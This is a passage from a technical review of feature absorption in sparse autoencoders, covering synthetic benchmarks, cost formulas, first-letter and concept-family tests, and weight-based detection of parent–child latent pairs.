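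One of Chanin's controls would make a good first test of the absorption score. It shuffles an SAE's decoder, so that every latent fires as before but writes another latent's direction. The sparse probing score barely changed, from 0.858 to 0.857, because sparse probing uses only the activations. In the projection test, the S latent would still fire on words that start with S but would write an unrelated direction, so the main latents' share of the S direction should fall sharply and the absorption score should rise.

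### Planting a hierarchy in synthetic data

The known features in the audit come from a benchmark that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built by scaling up the approach of the four-feature toy model. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and it generates each artificial activation in five steps:

1. Choose which features are present. The most common appear in about 40% of inputs and the rarest in 0.05%, with weak random correlations between them.
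2. Draw a strength for each, typically between 4 and 5.
3. Remove any child whose parent is absent. If several children of the same parent remain, keep one at random.
4. Scale each child's strength by its parent's, so that a strong "dog" comes with a strong "golden retriever".
5. Multiply each feature's direction by its strength and add up the results, plus a constant offset.

The hierarchy consists of 128 trees. Each has a root, four children, 16 grandchildren and 64 great-grandchildren, so the trees contain 10,880 features and the other 5,504 belong to no tree. The feature directions are random unit vectors, adjusted slightly to reduce their overlap.

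Removing children would make them rarer than intended, so the generator first raises their frequency. Suppose a parent appears in 10% of inputs and each of its four children should appear in 2%. Each child should then appear in 20% of the inputs that contain the parent. To compensate for the cases in which a sibling is kept instead, the generator multiplies this rate by $1 + 3 \times 0.2 = 1.6$ and samples each child at 32%. After the random choice between siblings, each child appears in very nearly 2% of all inputs.

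Because the generator records every feature, researchers can compare an SAE's latents with the true features. One score is the average cosine similarity between the directions of paired latents and features. Another is each latent's F1 as a detector for the feature it matches best. Absorption lowers both scores, although neither measures absorption specifically. In the four-feature toy model, for example, the parent's latent missed a fifth of the inputs containing the parent feature, which gives it an F1 of 0.89. The child's latent pointed halfway between the two features, so its cosine similarity to the child feature fell from 1 to 0.71.

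Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAE designs with 4,096 latents each, at L0 values from 15 to 45 and with five seeds per setting. Matryoshka SAEs reconstructed poorly but recovered the features best, with an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained on labels reached 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. Matching-pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but did poorly on both recovery scores. The pattern held in a second version with deeper, narrower trees, which had two children per parent and six levels below the root.

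The first-letter tests rank these two designs in the same order. Matryoshka SAEs had low absorption scores, and matching-pursuit SAEs had high ones in the comparison by Cao and colleagues. So designs with low absorption scores also recover planted features better, at least at these extremes. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because the SAEs have a quarter as many latents as there are features, which also causes hedging. An F1 of 0.88 could reflect absorption, hedging, overlapping directions or all three, and the experiments don't separate their effects.

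Matching-pursuit SAEs can also fail for a reason unrelated to parent and child features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, which makes the features overlap more, these SAEs explained more of the variance but recovered the features less well, because they had learned to exploit chance overlaps between directions.

The absorption score would be simple to test directly on this data. The generator records when a parent is present, so one could count the inputs where the parent is present but its latent is inactive and a child's latent supplies the parent's direction, then compare that count with the SAEBench score. Neither Chanin nor Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report such a test.

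A perfect SAE might still score above zero, because SAEBench's published settings count accidental alignments as absorption. If the probe direction equals the parent's direction, and about 30 other latents are active with equal strengths and random directions in 768 dimensions, the average score would be around 0.15 without any absorption. A trained probe might avoid some of this overlap, so the real figure could be lower.

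### When a parent latent replaces its children

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for when absorption becomes the most efficient way to represent a family of concepts. But its "parent absorption" is almost the reverse of the error in the spelling tests, because a general latent such as "fruit" replaces separate latents for "apple", "banana" and "pear".

In their data model, the parent is a unit vector $v$, and each child is the parent's direction plus a part of its own:

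$$u_i = v + \alpha r_i$$

The vectors $r_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to $v$ and to each other, and $\alpha$ sets how distinct the children are. Each child appears independently of the others. When the active children form a set $S$ with $k$ members, the activation is their sum:

$$x = k\,v + \alpha\sum_{i\in S} r_i$$

The loss of a representation is its squared reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ for every active latent. Zhang and colleagues' theorem compares the options in the first two rows of the table. The third row is the arrangement a reader would want, with one latent for the parent and one for each child's own part.

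| Representation | Active latents | Squared error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per child | $k$ | 0 | $\lambda k$ |
| One latent for the parent | 1 | $\alpha^2 k$ | $\lambda + \alpha^2 k$ |
| Parent latent and child latents | $k+1$ | 0 | $\lambda(k+1)$ |

The single parent latent costs no more than the child latents when

$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With three active children and $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, the threshold is $\lambda = 0.375$. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the loss is 1.5 with the child latents and 1.25 with the parent latent. At $\lambda = 0.3$, the child latents give the lower loss, 0.9 compared with 1.05 for the parent latent.

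When only one child is active, using the parent latent is never better, because it saves no latents and loses the part specific to the child. Only one child is active in the spelling tests, because each token is a single word. The formula therefore predicts no parent absorption in these tests at any penalty, although the kind of absorption that Chanin and colleagues found is common.

The original error appears in the table as the difference between the first and third rows. When child latents also carry the parent's direction, one fewer latent is always active than in the readable arrangement. So the alternative to "parent absorption" in HiPACE looks much like what Chanin and colleagues call absorption. The data model can't show a parent latent with exceptions in quite the original sense, because the parent never appears without a child.

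Zhang and colleagues recognise in an appendix that their theorem concerns which latents the dictionary contains, not latents that fail to fire on some examples of a concept. However, they say that the child's latent fails to fire, and they attribute this to the L1 penalty. In the original account of absorption, it is the parent's latent that fails to fire. These failures also occur in batch TopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty.

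They first tested the formula on 30 combinations of family size and $\alpha^2$, with 20,000 synthetic inputs each. For each combination, they computed the loss under both options and found the penalty at which using the parent latent gave the lower loss on at least half of the inputs with two or more active children. This penalty was always within 5.3% of the formula's prediction. But the formula comes from comparing the same two losses, so the test mainly checks whether one typical value of $k$ can stand for a mixture of inputs.

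Training TopK SAEs is a harder test because the SAEs could learn other solutions. They switched to the parent latent at about the predicted sparsity in 12 of 16 combinations. In the other four, which all had 16 children, they kept a parent latent alongside latents for the children's own parts.

Zhang and colleagues' original test on a real model, Pythia-160M, failed. They had registered it in advance, using word families from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They measured how often the words in a family shared the same most active latent, and expected less sharing in families with a higher predicted threshold. They required a correlation of −0.6 or lower but got +0.41, largely because both the sharing and the predicted threshold depended on family size.

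They then developed another measure on 50 families. It compares how closely the SAE's decoder directions match the family's shared direction with how closely they match the individual children. After controlling for family size, its correlation with the predicted threshold was −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. They applied the same method, unchanged, to new families and found correlations of −0.61 at layer 6 (75 families) and −0.91 at layer 11 (41 families). Random groups of words didn't reproduce these correlations.

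The result repeated on new families, so the regularity is real, but its cause is less clear. The predicted threshold and the family directions come from the same model activations, so the correlation may partly reflect how tightly the model clusters related words rather than how the SAE divides them between latents. Adding the parent direction to the model's activations also had the same median effect on its answers as adding a child direction. None of these measurements shows whether a parent's latent fails to activate on some of the parent's words, so HiPACE can't confirm or refute the absorption scores from spelling.

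### Misses that are not absorption

A revised version of *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* returns to first letters and tests the absorption measures on real SAEs, using 36 from SAEBench for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. These cover two designs, ReLU and TopK, each with three widths and six sparsity levels. The researchers used nearly 169,000 tokens and kept a fifth for testing. Their criteria for an absorbed token were close to those of SAEBench's full absorption rate.

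Across the SAEs, the share of a letter's tokens that the main latents missed had a correlation of only 0.15 with this absorption rate, so it is a poor predictor of how much absorption an SAE has. When the researchers counted only misses on which another letter-related latent fired, the correlation rose to 0.95. They considered a latent letter-related if the letter was at least five times as common for that latent as in the whole vocabulary. The higher correlation is partly built in, because both measures require a silent main latent and another latent related to the letter.

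ReLU SAEs with an L0 below about 50 account for most of the gap. Their main latents fired on only 9 to 70% of a letter's tokens, and usually no other latent took over on the rest. No ReLU SAE had an absorption rate above 7.8%, while the TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents had rates of 22 to 32% at L0 values of 20 to 40.

In SAEBench's published comparison, by contrast, ReLU SAEs had the highest absorption scores of any design, probably because the fractional score also counts ordinary misses. A ReLU SAE that fails to detect a letter therefore looks like one with severe absorption. A higher score for one of these two designs does not reliably mean that it has more absorption.

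Some misses come from the language model. Many of the tokens that the M latent missed were Indonesian verbs with a prefix such as *mem-* or *men-*, whose first letter Gemma seems to represent weakly. The probe classified 243 of these missed verbs correctly, but other latents had absorbed the letter in just six of them.

The same study found that the probe may be unnecessary. Its alternative measure counts tokens on which no main latent fires but another latent does, if at least half of the tokens that activate that other latent start with the letter. Across the TopK SAEs, this count had a correlation of 0.975 with the probe-based rate, which rose to 0.993 when the main latents were also chosen without a probe. The method still requires labels, and it doesn't show whether the other latent writes the letter's direction.

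### Whether absorbing latents are children

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* found 7,067 latents that absorbed a letter on at least three test tokens, spread across 31 of the 36 SAEs. It counted a latent as lying inside its parent latent if at least 70% of the tokens that activated it also activated the parent. None of the 7,067 latents met this threshold. The paper concludes that absorption is an overlap between two concepts, neither of which contains the other, rather than a child absorbing its parent.

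Part of this result follows from the definition of absorption. If the S latent doesn't activate on any form of "short", it shares no tokens with a latent for "short", even though all of that latent's tokens start with S. The more complete the absorption, the less the two latents overlap. Chanin and colleagues describe a hierarchy between the concepts, and under their account the latents won't reproduce it.

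The test could have come out differently, though, because a latent needed only three absorbed tokens to qualify. It could have fired alongside the parent latent most of the time and absorbed the letter only occasionally, but no latent in the study did this.

In the six TopK SAEs with the most absorption, about half of the tokens that activated the absorbing latents started with a letter other than the one absorbed. Many of these latents responded to a word and its translations, such as "love", "Liebe", "aime" and "amor". The token "love" implies the letter L, but the concept of love in any language doesn't, so these latents are not strictly children of the letter. This corrects the account in which one English word absorbs its first letter.

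The clearest example comes from a TopK SAE with about 4,000 latents and an L0 of 40. Its S latent missed 682 test tokens that start with S. Other latents absorbed the letter in 486 of them, and latent 2108 alone accounted for 306. That latent fires on the letters "st" anywhere in a token, as in "stasis" and "RestController", and 56% of the tokens it fires on start with S. For the S latent, the figure is only 76%, and many of the remaining tokens have an S near the beginning.

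Whether latent 2108 is a child depends on the cutoff. It fails if at least 70% of its tokens must start with S, but it passes the 50% cutoff that the same study uses for its probe-free count. The conclusion that absorbing latents are not children therefore uses a different definition of a child than the conclusion that counting child latents measures absorption almost perfectly.

The cost argument for absorption also survives a looser definition. Suppose a share $q$ of the inputs that activate a specific latent contain the parent, always at strength 1. If the parent's latent fires whenever it should, the extra cost is $\lambda q$ per input on average, with $\lambda$ as the price of an active latent. If it stays silent, the specific latent can write a fixed amount $w$ of the parent's direction instead, which leaves an average squared error of

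$$q(1-w)^2 + (1-q)w^2$$

This is smallest at $w = q$, where it equals $q(1-q)$. Silence therefore gives a lower loss whenever $\lambda > 1-q$. For a strict child, $q$ is 1 and any penalty is enough. For a latent like 2108, with $q = 0.56$, the penalty has to exceed 0.44. Real latents can vary how strongly they fire, so these numbers are only illustrative, but absorption seems easiest for strict children and possible for others too.

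The effect of sparsity in the study fits this. In TopK SAEs with 65,000 latents, when a child latent (by the looser definition) fired, the main letter latent also fired 41% of the time at an L0 of 40, 91% at an L0 of 160 and 99% at an L0 of 640. So latents that look like overlapping neighbours at one sparsity level look like parent and child at another. The 99% figure is less impressive than it seems, because at that L0 the main latent for one letter fired on at least half of the tokens for about nine letters.

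The parent latent also becomes inactive for a different reason than in the toy model, where its encoder learns to switch it off. At an L0 of 20, the parent latent's input was still positive on 85 to 96% of the tokens that only a child latent detected, but it stayed inactive because 20 other latents had larger values. In SAEs with an L0 of 80 or more, it typically ranked between 500th and 2,900th, so allowing a few more active latents wouldn't have activated it.

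The definition of a child matters because absorption was spread over many latents. In the SAE with 65,000 latents and an L0 of 40, each letter had about 79 absorbing latents, and it took 26 of them to account for half of the absorbed tokens. A search limited to latents that fire only on words starting with the letter would miss many of these. The same could happen with any hierarchy if researchers look for absorption only among the children they have listed.

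## Measuring absorption on hierarchies other than spelling

Both absorption tests need a parent concept with known labels, a probe that finds it and an SAE. The concept doesn't have to involve letters, so researchers could also test continents or animals. Few have done so, because most hierarchies lack something that spelling provides without extra work.

### What the tests need from a hierarchy

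| Requirement | First letters | Cities, countries and continents |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable labels for the parent | A few lines of code label every token | A database lists each city's country, but there is a Córdoba in Spain and another in Argentina |
| A child that always implies the parent | "short" always starts with S | Mumbai is always in Asia, but Istanbul is partly in Europe |
| A parent that the probe can find | Readable almost to the model's last layer | May depend on the layer and the prompt |
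| A known position to read | Each word is one token | "New Delhi" takes more than one |

The second requirement applies to the features in the model as well as the facts about the world. Mumbai is in Asia, but a model may not represent "Asia" when processing a restaurant review that mentions Mumbai. If it doesn't, the Asia latent should stay off. Both tests try to exclude such cases by counting only tokens that the probe classifies correctly, but this works only if the probe detects "Asia" itself rather than something correlated with it.

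The token position matters because a language model that reads from left to right can't recognise New Delhi at "New". The last token of the name is the natural place to read, but the parent may appear there at a later layer than the child. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) covers names of several tokens, such as the baseball player Babe Ruth, and maps the child's representation at an earlier layer to the parent's at a later one. An SAE reads a single layer, and if that layer represents "India" but not yet "Asia", it contains no representation of the parent to absorb.

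The ablation test also needs a question that the model can answer in one token. "Asia" and "Europe" would probably work, but "North America" and "South America" differ only in their first word.

### Testing an Asia latent on Indian cities

Suppose an SAE has a latent that seems to detect Asian places, and another for India. To find out whether the India latent has absorbed "Asia", a researcher could adapt the spelling procedure as follows:

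1. List cities with their countries and continents. Drop any name that occurs on two continents, and sample the same number of cities from each country.
2. Put each city in a prompt with a few solved examples, ending in "Mumbai is on the continent of", and record the activation at the last token of the city's name.
3. Train a probe for each continent and test it on held-out cities.
4. Use k-sparse probing to find the main latents for Asia.
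5. Take the Indian cities that the probe classifies as Asian, and measure how much of the probe direction each latent supplies.
6. Remove the India latent and see whether the model becomes less likely to answer "Asia".

Step 5 might give results like these invented ones, in which the activation's total projection onto the probe direction is 10 for every city.

| City | Asia latent supplies | India latent supplies | Other latents supply | Reading |
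|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osaka | 8 | 0 | 1 | No absorption |
| Mumbai | 0 | 7 | 1 | Full absorption |
| Chennai | 3 | 5 | 1 | Partial absorption |
| Pune | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | Ordinary miss |

Equal sampling in step 1 prevents an error that is rare in the spelling tests. Suppose India had 20% of the Asian cities on the list, and the Asia latent fired on all the others. Its recall would be 0.80 and its F1 0.89. Adding the India latent would raise F1 to 1, a gain of 0.11, when a latent needs a gain of only 0.03 to join the main set. The India latent would then count as a harmless split, and the test would detect no absorption. With equal samples from 40 countries, India has 2.5% of the cities, and adding its latent raises F1 by only about 0.01.

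The hierarchy also has a level below countries, that of cities. A latent for Mumbai could absorb both "India" and "Asia", so that neither the India latent nor the Asia latent would fire on Mumbai. A search limited to country latents would miss this absorption.

### When "Asia" is only a sum of countries

A more serious difficulty is that a probe can recognise Asian cities even if the model has no direction for Asia. Suppose the model has a separate direction for each of 40 Asian countries, all perpendicular and of length 1. A linear classifier can add them up:

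$$p = \frac{1}{\sqrt{40}}\sum_{j=1}^{40} c_j$$

Here $c_j$ is the direction for country $j$. Each country's direction has a cosine similarity of $1/\sqrt{40} \approx 0.16$ with this probe direction, which is higher than the 0.12 for the latent that absorbed the S in "short". An India latent whose decoder contains only the India direction would account for the whole projection for every Indian city, so it would look like an absorbing latent even though there was no parent for it to absorb.

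With no Asia latent available, k-sparse probing would select country latents instead. Each would add 2.5 percentage points to recall. The first ten would each raise F1 by more than 0.03, and SAEBench stops at ten. The other 30 countries, which make up three quarters of the tokens, would then count as fully absorbed, so a perfect SAE for a model with no concept of Asia would get an absorption score of about 0.75.

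A real probe would also subtract the directions of countries elsewhere. If it weighted 87 countries equally, the similarity would fall to about 0.11, still well above the usual threshold of 0.025.

Spelling largely avoids this problem because researchers test the letter probes on words left out of training. A probe that had only added up the directions of its training words would fail on new ones. Held-out cities are a much weaker check, since they come from the same countries as the training cities. An equivalent test would leave out whole countries, for example by training the Asia probe without Indian cities and then testing it on them. If the probe failed, there would be no shared Asia direction for the India latent to absorb. If it succeeded, the countries would share something, though perhaps only a regional style of place name.

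As another check, a researcher could pick 40 countries at random, label them as a made-up continent and run the whole test again. Any absorption measured this way would come from the summing.

Ablation alone doesn't show whether an India latent has absorbed "Asia". If later layers derive the continent from the country, ablating a latent that represents only India will also make the answer "Asia" less likely. In the "short" case study, Chanin and colleagues addressed a similar concern by removing the probe direction from the latent before ablating it. The ablation then had no significant effect. This test is weaker evidence here, because later layers might add up the countries in the same way as the probe.

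### How models might arrange parents and children

Whether a model has an Asia direction is a question about the geometry of its concepts. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, argue that hierarchy appears as perpendicularity. They give each concept a vector $\ell$, with a length as well as a direction, and derive that

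$$\ell_{animal} \perp (\ell_{mammal} - \ell_{animal})$$

The vector for a child concept such as "mammal" is therefore the vector for its parent, "animal", plus a perpendicular component. Park and colleagues measure these angles with the causal inner product, a modified dot product that puts the vectors for contexts and for output words into one space.

If countries follow this pattern, each country's vector is an Asia vector plus a country-specific part. The table compares this arrangement with a model that has only country directions, assuming 40 countries whose country-specific parts are perpendicular to each other and as long as the Asia vector.

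| Cosine similarity | Shared Asia direction | Countries only |
|---|---|---|
| India and the average of the 40 countries | About 0.7 | 0.16 |
| India and Japan | 0.5 | 0 |
| The average of the 40 countries and the true Asia direction | 0.99 | No such direction |

Averaging over countries works if the shared direction exists, because the average is then almost exactly that direction. This depends on whether countries on the same continent have more in common than countries on different ones, which a researcher could measure before running any absorption test.

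The geometry also makes absorption harder to define. If the model's own vector for India includes Asia, then an India latent that writes both could accurately copy what the model does. It still counts as absorption if the Asia latent does not fire as a result, and anyone relying on the Asia latent would still miss Indian cities.

The evidence for this geometry is substantial but disputed. Park and colleagues first tested it on 957 WordNet concepts using Gemma, and the published version of their paper adds LLaMA-3. They also report that in Gemma-2B, cosine similarities between concept vectors follow the concepts' distances in WordNet.

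The critique *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* reports that the same perpendicularity appears practically everywhere, even where no hierarchy exists. A longer version, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, supports this with theoretical arguments. If the critique is right, perpendicular vectors are poor evidence that a model has a parent concept. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) offers a different mundane explanation, that the pattern comes from which words tend to appear together in text.

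The pattern also fails in at least one domain with exact definitions. In *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, Gangloff (2026) built a bank of 201 mathematical concepts, including 101 structures such as groups and rings. Two structures are linked if every instance of one is also an instance of the other. With the estimator that Park and colleagues use, parents and children in this hierarchy were not perpendicular in the expected way. Gangloff then computed a vector for each concept by averaging activations over texts about it and subtracting the average over all concepts. These vectors reflected how close two structures were in the hierarchy but not which one included the other.

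The models did represent the missing relation. A probe could detect from the activations whether an object was an instance of a structure. Concept vectors also reflected the relation when Gangloff computed them from questions about objects and read the activation at the token naming the object. This suggests that, in an absorption test, a parent may be hard to find in ordinary text but easier to find in questions about it.

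### Last letters and capitalisation

In August 2026 kubadvorak also ran both kinds of test on other properties that code can label, starting with a token's last letter. Absorption varied with L0 in the same way as for first letters and was about as common, or more common at medium and high L0. Absorption is therefore not limited to the start of a word, but this property still concerns spelling.

The other main property was whether a token begins with a capital. Here the two tests disagreed.

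| Test | Capitalisation | First letters |
|---|---|---|
| Projection variant | 0.12, against 0.03 for random directions | 0.53 |
| Ablation, Gemma-2-2B | 0 of 727 tokens | About 0.03 |
| Ablation, Gemma-2-9B | 0 of 273 tokens | 0.045 |

The projection result comes from 130 tokens, so 0.12 is about 16 tokens, compared with about four for a random direction. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small.

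kubadvorak checked whether the zeros had a dull explanation. The larger model could do the task, with an accuracy of 0.91. The ablation test also worked at that layer and L0, since it found absorption for first letters there. And when kubadvorak made the spelling prompts harder, until accuracy on first letters also fell to about 0.9, the test still gave a rate of 0.017 to 0.035. At the bottom of that range, a sample of 273 tokens would contain about five absorbed ones, and the chance of finding none would be about 1%. This assumes that the rates for spelling and capitalisation count the same kinds of token, which the post doesn't make clear.

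kubadvorak concludes that the standard SAEBench metric over-reports absorption. The evidence supports a narrower claim, because the variant in the post is not the SAEBench score. It flags a token when one latent outside the main set dominates the others, apparently by supplying at least three times as much of the probe direction as the next. Neither SAEBench measure uses such a ratio. Under this rule, a latent that supplies 3% of the projection can qualify if the next supplies only 1%, whereas full absorption requires at least 40%. The result therefore shows that this variant can detect something that the model's answer doesn't depend on, and the same might be true of the SAEBench measures, but nobody has run them on capitalisation.

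Capitalisation may also be a poor hierarchy. The latent that absorbed the S in "short" also fires on "SHORT". Both start with S, but only "SHORT" starts with a capital, so a latent like this can't absorb capitalisation without being wrong part of the time. Names such as "Paris" would imply capitalisation more strictly, but they are only some of the capitalised tokens. kubadvorak suggests another reason, that an SAE with 16,000 latents spreads such a common property over several of them, as in *Feature Hedging*.

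According to the post, capitalisation is the only property outside spelling with enough tokens to test properly. Words in all capitals and common suffixes had between 9 and 33 tokens. The results are also limited to Gemma Scope SAEs of a single design.

### Ten families of concepts

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* tests hierarchies based on meaning instead of spelling. It uses ten families of 4 to 16 members each: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, directions, seasons, languages and animals. The family is the parent, so "Tuesday" implies "weekday".

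The researchers collected occurrences of each member in ordinary web text, along with background tokens, and recorded GPT-2 small's activations at layer 7. They trained a linear probe to recognise each family on half the examples and tested it on the rest. They then selected main latents and computed absorption in the same way as for first letters. Natural text is more realistic than a spelling prompt, but its labels are less certain. For a separate steering experiment, they had to restrict "May" and "March" to dates.

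Their mean score uses stricter settings than the ones SAEBench published. It counts at most three absorbing latents, each of which must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.1 with the probe direction, and together they must account for at least 40% of the projection. An ordinary miss therefore scores zero. The table gives the results for dictionaries of 24,576 latents with an L0 of 120.

| SAE | Mean, first letters | Mean, families | Full, first letters | Full, families |
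|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 21.7% | 52.7% | 22.8% | 25.0% |
| BatchTopK | 25.3% | 55.2% | 21.4% | 29.6% |
| Matryoshka | 37.5% | 46.4% | 35.0% | 25.2% |
| Subspace-aware | 11.3% | 23.9% | 8.7% | 10.9% |

The mean absorption score is about twice as high for families as for letters in the TopK and BatchTopK SAEs. The strict count differs little between the two, and families show less absorption than letters in the Matryoshka SAEs. The family figures are also noisy. The TopK mean of 52.7% has a standard deviation of 18 points across three seeds.

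Small families are where the summing problem is worst. If a family has 16 members with perpendicular directions and no direction of its own, each member has a similarity of 0.25 with the family probe. With four members, the figure is 0.5. Both pass the threshold of 0.1 comfortably. The search for main latents can hide the problem or create it. Seven weekday latents would all join the main set, since each raises F1 by more than 0.03, and the score would be zero. With 16 equally common animals and a limit of ten main latents, the last six animals would count as fully absorbed, for a score of 0.375. (The first-letter version of the test has that limit, and the family version probably keeps it.)

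The researchers ran no ablation test on the families and no control with random groups of words, so the figures don't show the model has a parent concept that the SAE has absorbed. The paper's theory is that a family such as the months occupies several dimensions, and that latents with one direction each have to divide it between them, which suggests splitting rather than absorption.

The subspace-aware design addresses this by switching latents on in groups of six. One group can stay on for every weekday and use its six directions to represent which day it is. This comparison treats a whole group as one unit, so contributions within a group can't count as absorption, which accounts for some of the design's advantage. Shrinking the groups from six latents to two raised family absorption from 23.9% to 43.4%, but first-letter absorption only from 11.3% to 13.9%. Whatever the family score measures,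 it depends much more than the first-letter score on how many directions a unit has.

Two of the first-letter results conflict with earlier work. Matryoshka SAEs had more absorption than TopK SAEs, whereas Cao and colleagues found the reverse in the same language model. For BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs of this width, absorption rose with L0, whereas it falls on Gemma. Comparing letters with families within the paper is therefore safer than comparing its percentages with those from other papers.

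### Prefixes, cities and species in text embeddings

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a large enough SAE with suitable sparsity should recover parents and children together, so parent latents lost as SAEs grow should eventually return. They tested this prediction on larger hierarchies.

They used two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, and trained TopK SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on about 90 million texts. Using a single vector avoids having to choose which token to read, but it also means the results may not carry over to the residual stream, where the other measurements were made.

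| Hierarchy | Inputs | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Prefixes | 200,000 common English words | 26 first letters and 216 two-letter prefixes |
| Geography | 69,182 cities | 6 continents and 87 countries |
| Organisms | 382,781 names for 123,495 species | 499, from kingdoms down to genera |

For each category, Peng and colleagues used half the data to choose the single latent and activation threshold that best detected it, then measured F1 on the other half. Average F1 was highest at one of the two largest widths for every level of all three hierarchies.

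The experiments measure how well latents detect concepts, but they don't check whether another latent supplies the parent's direction when the parent's latent misses an input. A low F1 could therefore come from absorption, splitting, false positives or a concept that the embedding doesn't contain.

The prefixes come closest to showing absorption. The table gives the share of words with each prefix on which the best latent for "starts with a" fired in the SAEs for Google's embedding model.

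| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

At a width of 2,048, the "a" latent misses most words that begin with "ab", "ap" or "as", and the SAE has a separate latent for each of those prefixes. The "ab" latent fires on 87% of "ab" words and must fire without the "a" latent on at least 63% of all "ab" words. Peng and colleagues express its decoder direction as 0.85 of the "ab" direction plus 0.36 of the parent "a" direction, using the largest SAE's latents as the true directions. The SAE has no "ah" latent at this width, and the "a" latent fires on every "ah" word.

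These are the two parts of absorption, a parent latent with gaps and child latents that carry its direction. There is no measurement on individual words, and no evidence that the embedding model's behaviour depends on the absorbed part. Using the largest SAE as a reference also assumes that its own latents are free of absorption.

Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active latents at the small widths and 128 at the two largest, so the return of the "a" latent at large widths can't be attributed to width alone. When they gave the smaller SAEs 128 as well, the dip disappeared. They conclude that overly tight sparsity may be the main cause, which agrees with the original theory of absorption. The experiment therefore doesn't contradict the finding that absorption gets worse with width in Gemma Scope.

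Cities were harder. When Peng and colleagues embedded the city names alone, no SAE of any width could reliably detect the continent, so they embedded the questions "what country is [city] in" for countries and "what continent is [city] in" for continents. The SAEs could then detect both.

That solution rules out the Asia test. The continent latents and the country latents fire on different texts, so nobody can check whether the Asia latent is inactive when the India latent fires. Still, the failure without a question suggests that a city's continent is not easy to read from these embeddings unless the text includes a question about it. In that case, an Asia latent that did not fire on "Mumbai" alone would be correct.

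Peng and colleagues also point out a limit on absorption that could matter more for meaning than for spelling. Suppose the parent has strength $z_p$ on an input, the child has strength $z_c$, and the child's latent writes $\delta$ units of the parent's direction for each unit of its own. The parent's latent then has to supply the remainder, $z_p - \delta z_c$. A latent can't be negative, so perfect reconstruction requires

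$$\delta \le \frac{z_p}{z_c}$$

on every input. The original proof gives both features a strength of 1, which allows full absorption. Peng and colleagues assume instead that a child can be far stronger than its parent, so that almost nothing can be absorbed without some error. A text about Mumbai might well represent the city strongly and the continent only faintly. An SAE could still accept the error in exchange for using fewer latents, but the exchange would be less attractive than it is for "short".

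### Stronger or weaker than on spelling

| Hierarchy | What the evidence shows | Compared with first letters |
|---|---|---|
| Last letters | Absorption | About as strong, sometimes stronger |
| Capitalisation | A few dominant latents, with no effect on the model's answers | Weaker |
| Ten concept families | Other latents supply the family probe's direction | Stronger by the mean score, similar by the strict count |
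| Two-letter prefixes | A parent latent with gaps, and child latents that carry part of its direction | Not comparable |
| Continents, countries and species | How well single latents detect each category | Not comparable |

The clearest cases of absorption all still involve letters. For concepts with meaning, none of these language-model studies shows both that a child latent has taken over the parent's direction and that the model uses what it writes. (Grandien and colleagues' evidence from images is a separate matter.)

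The two comparisons that go beyond letters give opposite results, and a bias could explain each one. Capitalisation has few strict children, which should make absorption rare. The concept families are small enough for a probe to add up their members, which can produce a high score where no parent exists. Measuring the absorption rate for concepts like "Asia" would require a hierarchy with strict children, a probe that works on countries outside its training data, and a comparison with invented continents.

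## Searching for absorption when no hierarchy is given

The ablation and projection tests both need a labelled parent concept. Most latents come without labels, so we have no probe to identify the inputs they should fire on. If a latent that seems to detect deception stays off on a suspicious passage, the cause could be absorption or an ordinary miss, or the passage could contain no deception, and nothing in the SAE directly shows which.

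Without labels, researchers can look for signs of absorption in an SAE's weights, in the effects of its latents on the model, and in how its latents differ from those of another SAE. But harmless differences between latents can produce the same signs, and no published method reliably distinguishes them from absorption.

### The pattern in the weights

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss, and their proof also gives the weights of an absorbed pair. Here $f_1$ is the parent's direction, $f_2$ is the child's, and $\delta$ is the amount of absorption.

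| Latent | Encoder direction | Decoder direction |
|---|---|---|
| Parent's | $f_1 - \delta f_2$ | $f_1$ |
| Child's | $f_2$ | $f_2 + \delta f_1$ |

As $\delta$ rises, the child's decoder gains some of the parent's direction, and the parent's encoder gains an equal negative amount of the child's.

The two features are perpendicular, so without absorption the latents have no overlap. With absorption, their similarities are

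$$\cos(\text{decoders}) = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}} \qquad\qquad \cos(\text{encoders}) = -\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{1+\delta^2}}$$

At full absorption ($\delta = 1$), the cosine similarity between the parent and child latents is 0.71 for their decoder directions and −0.71 for their encoder directions. A search could therefore look for pairs of latents with similar decoder directions but opposed encoder directions.

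The toy SAEs learned this pattern in training. It also appeared when the parent's strength varied and in the batch TopK version. It was weaker when the child sometimes occurred alone. Chanin and colleagues suggest using the mismatch between encoders and decoders to detect absorption, but they didn't try it and warn that the mismatch may have other causes. Nobody appears to have published a test on real SAEs.

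Overlapping features are one such cause. Suppose a model represents two unrelated features with directions whose similarity is 0.71. To measure each feature without picking up the other, the encoders have to cancel the overlap, and exact cancellation gives them a similarity of −0.71. The weights then match those of an absorbed pair, although neither feature implies the other. Superposition makes overlaps common, though most are much smaller than this.

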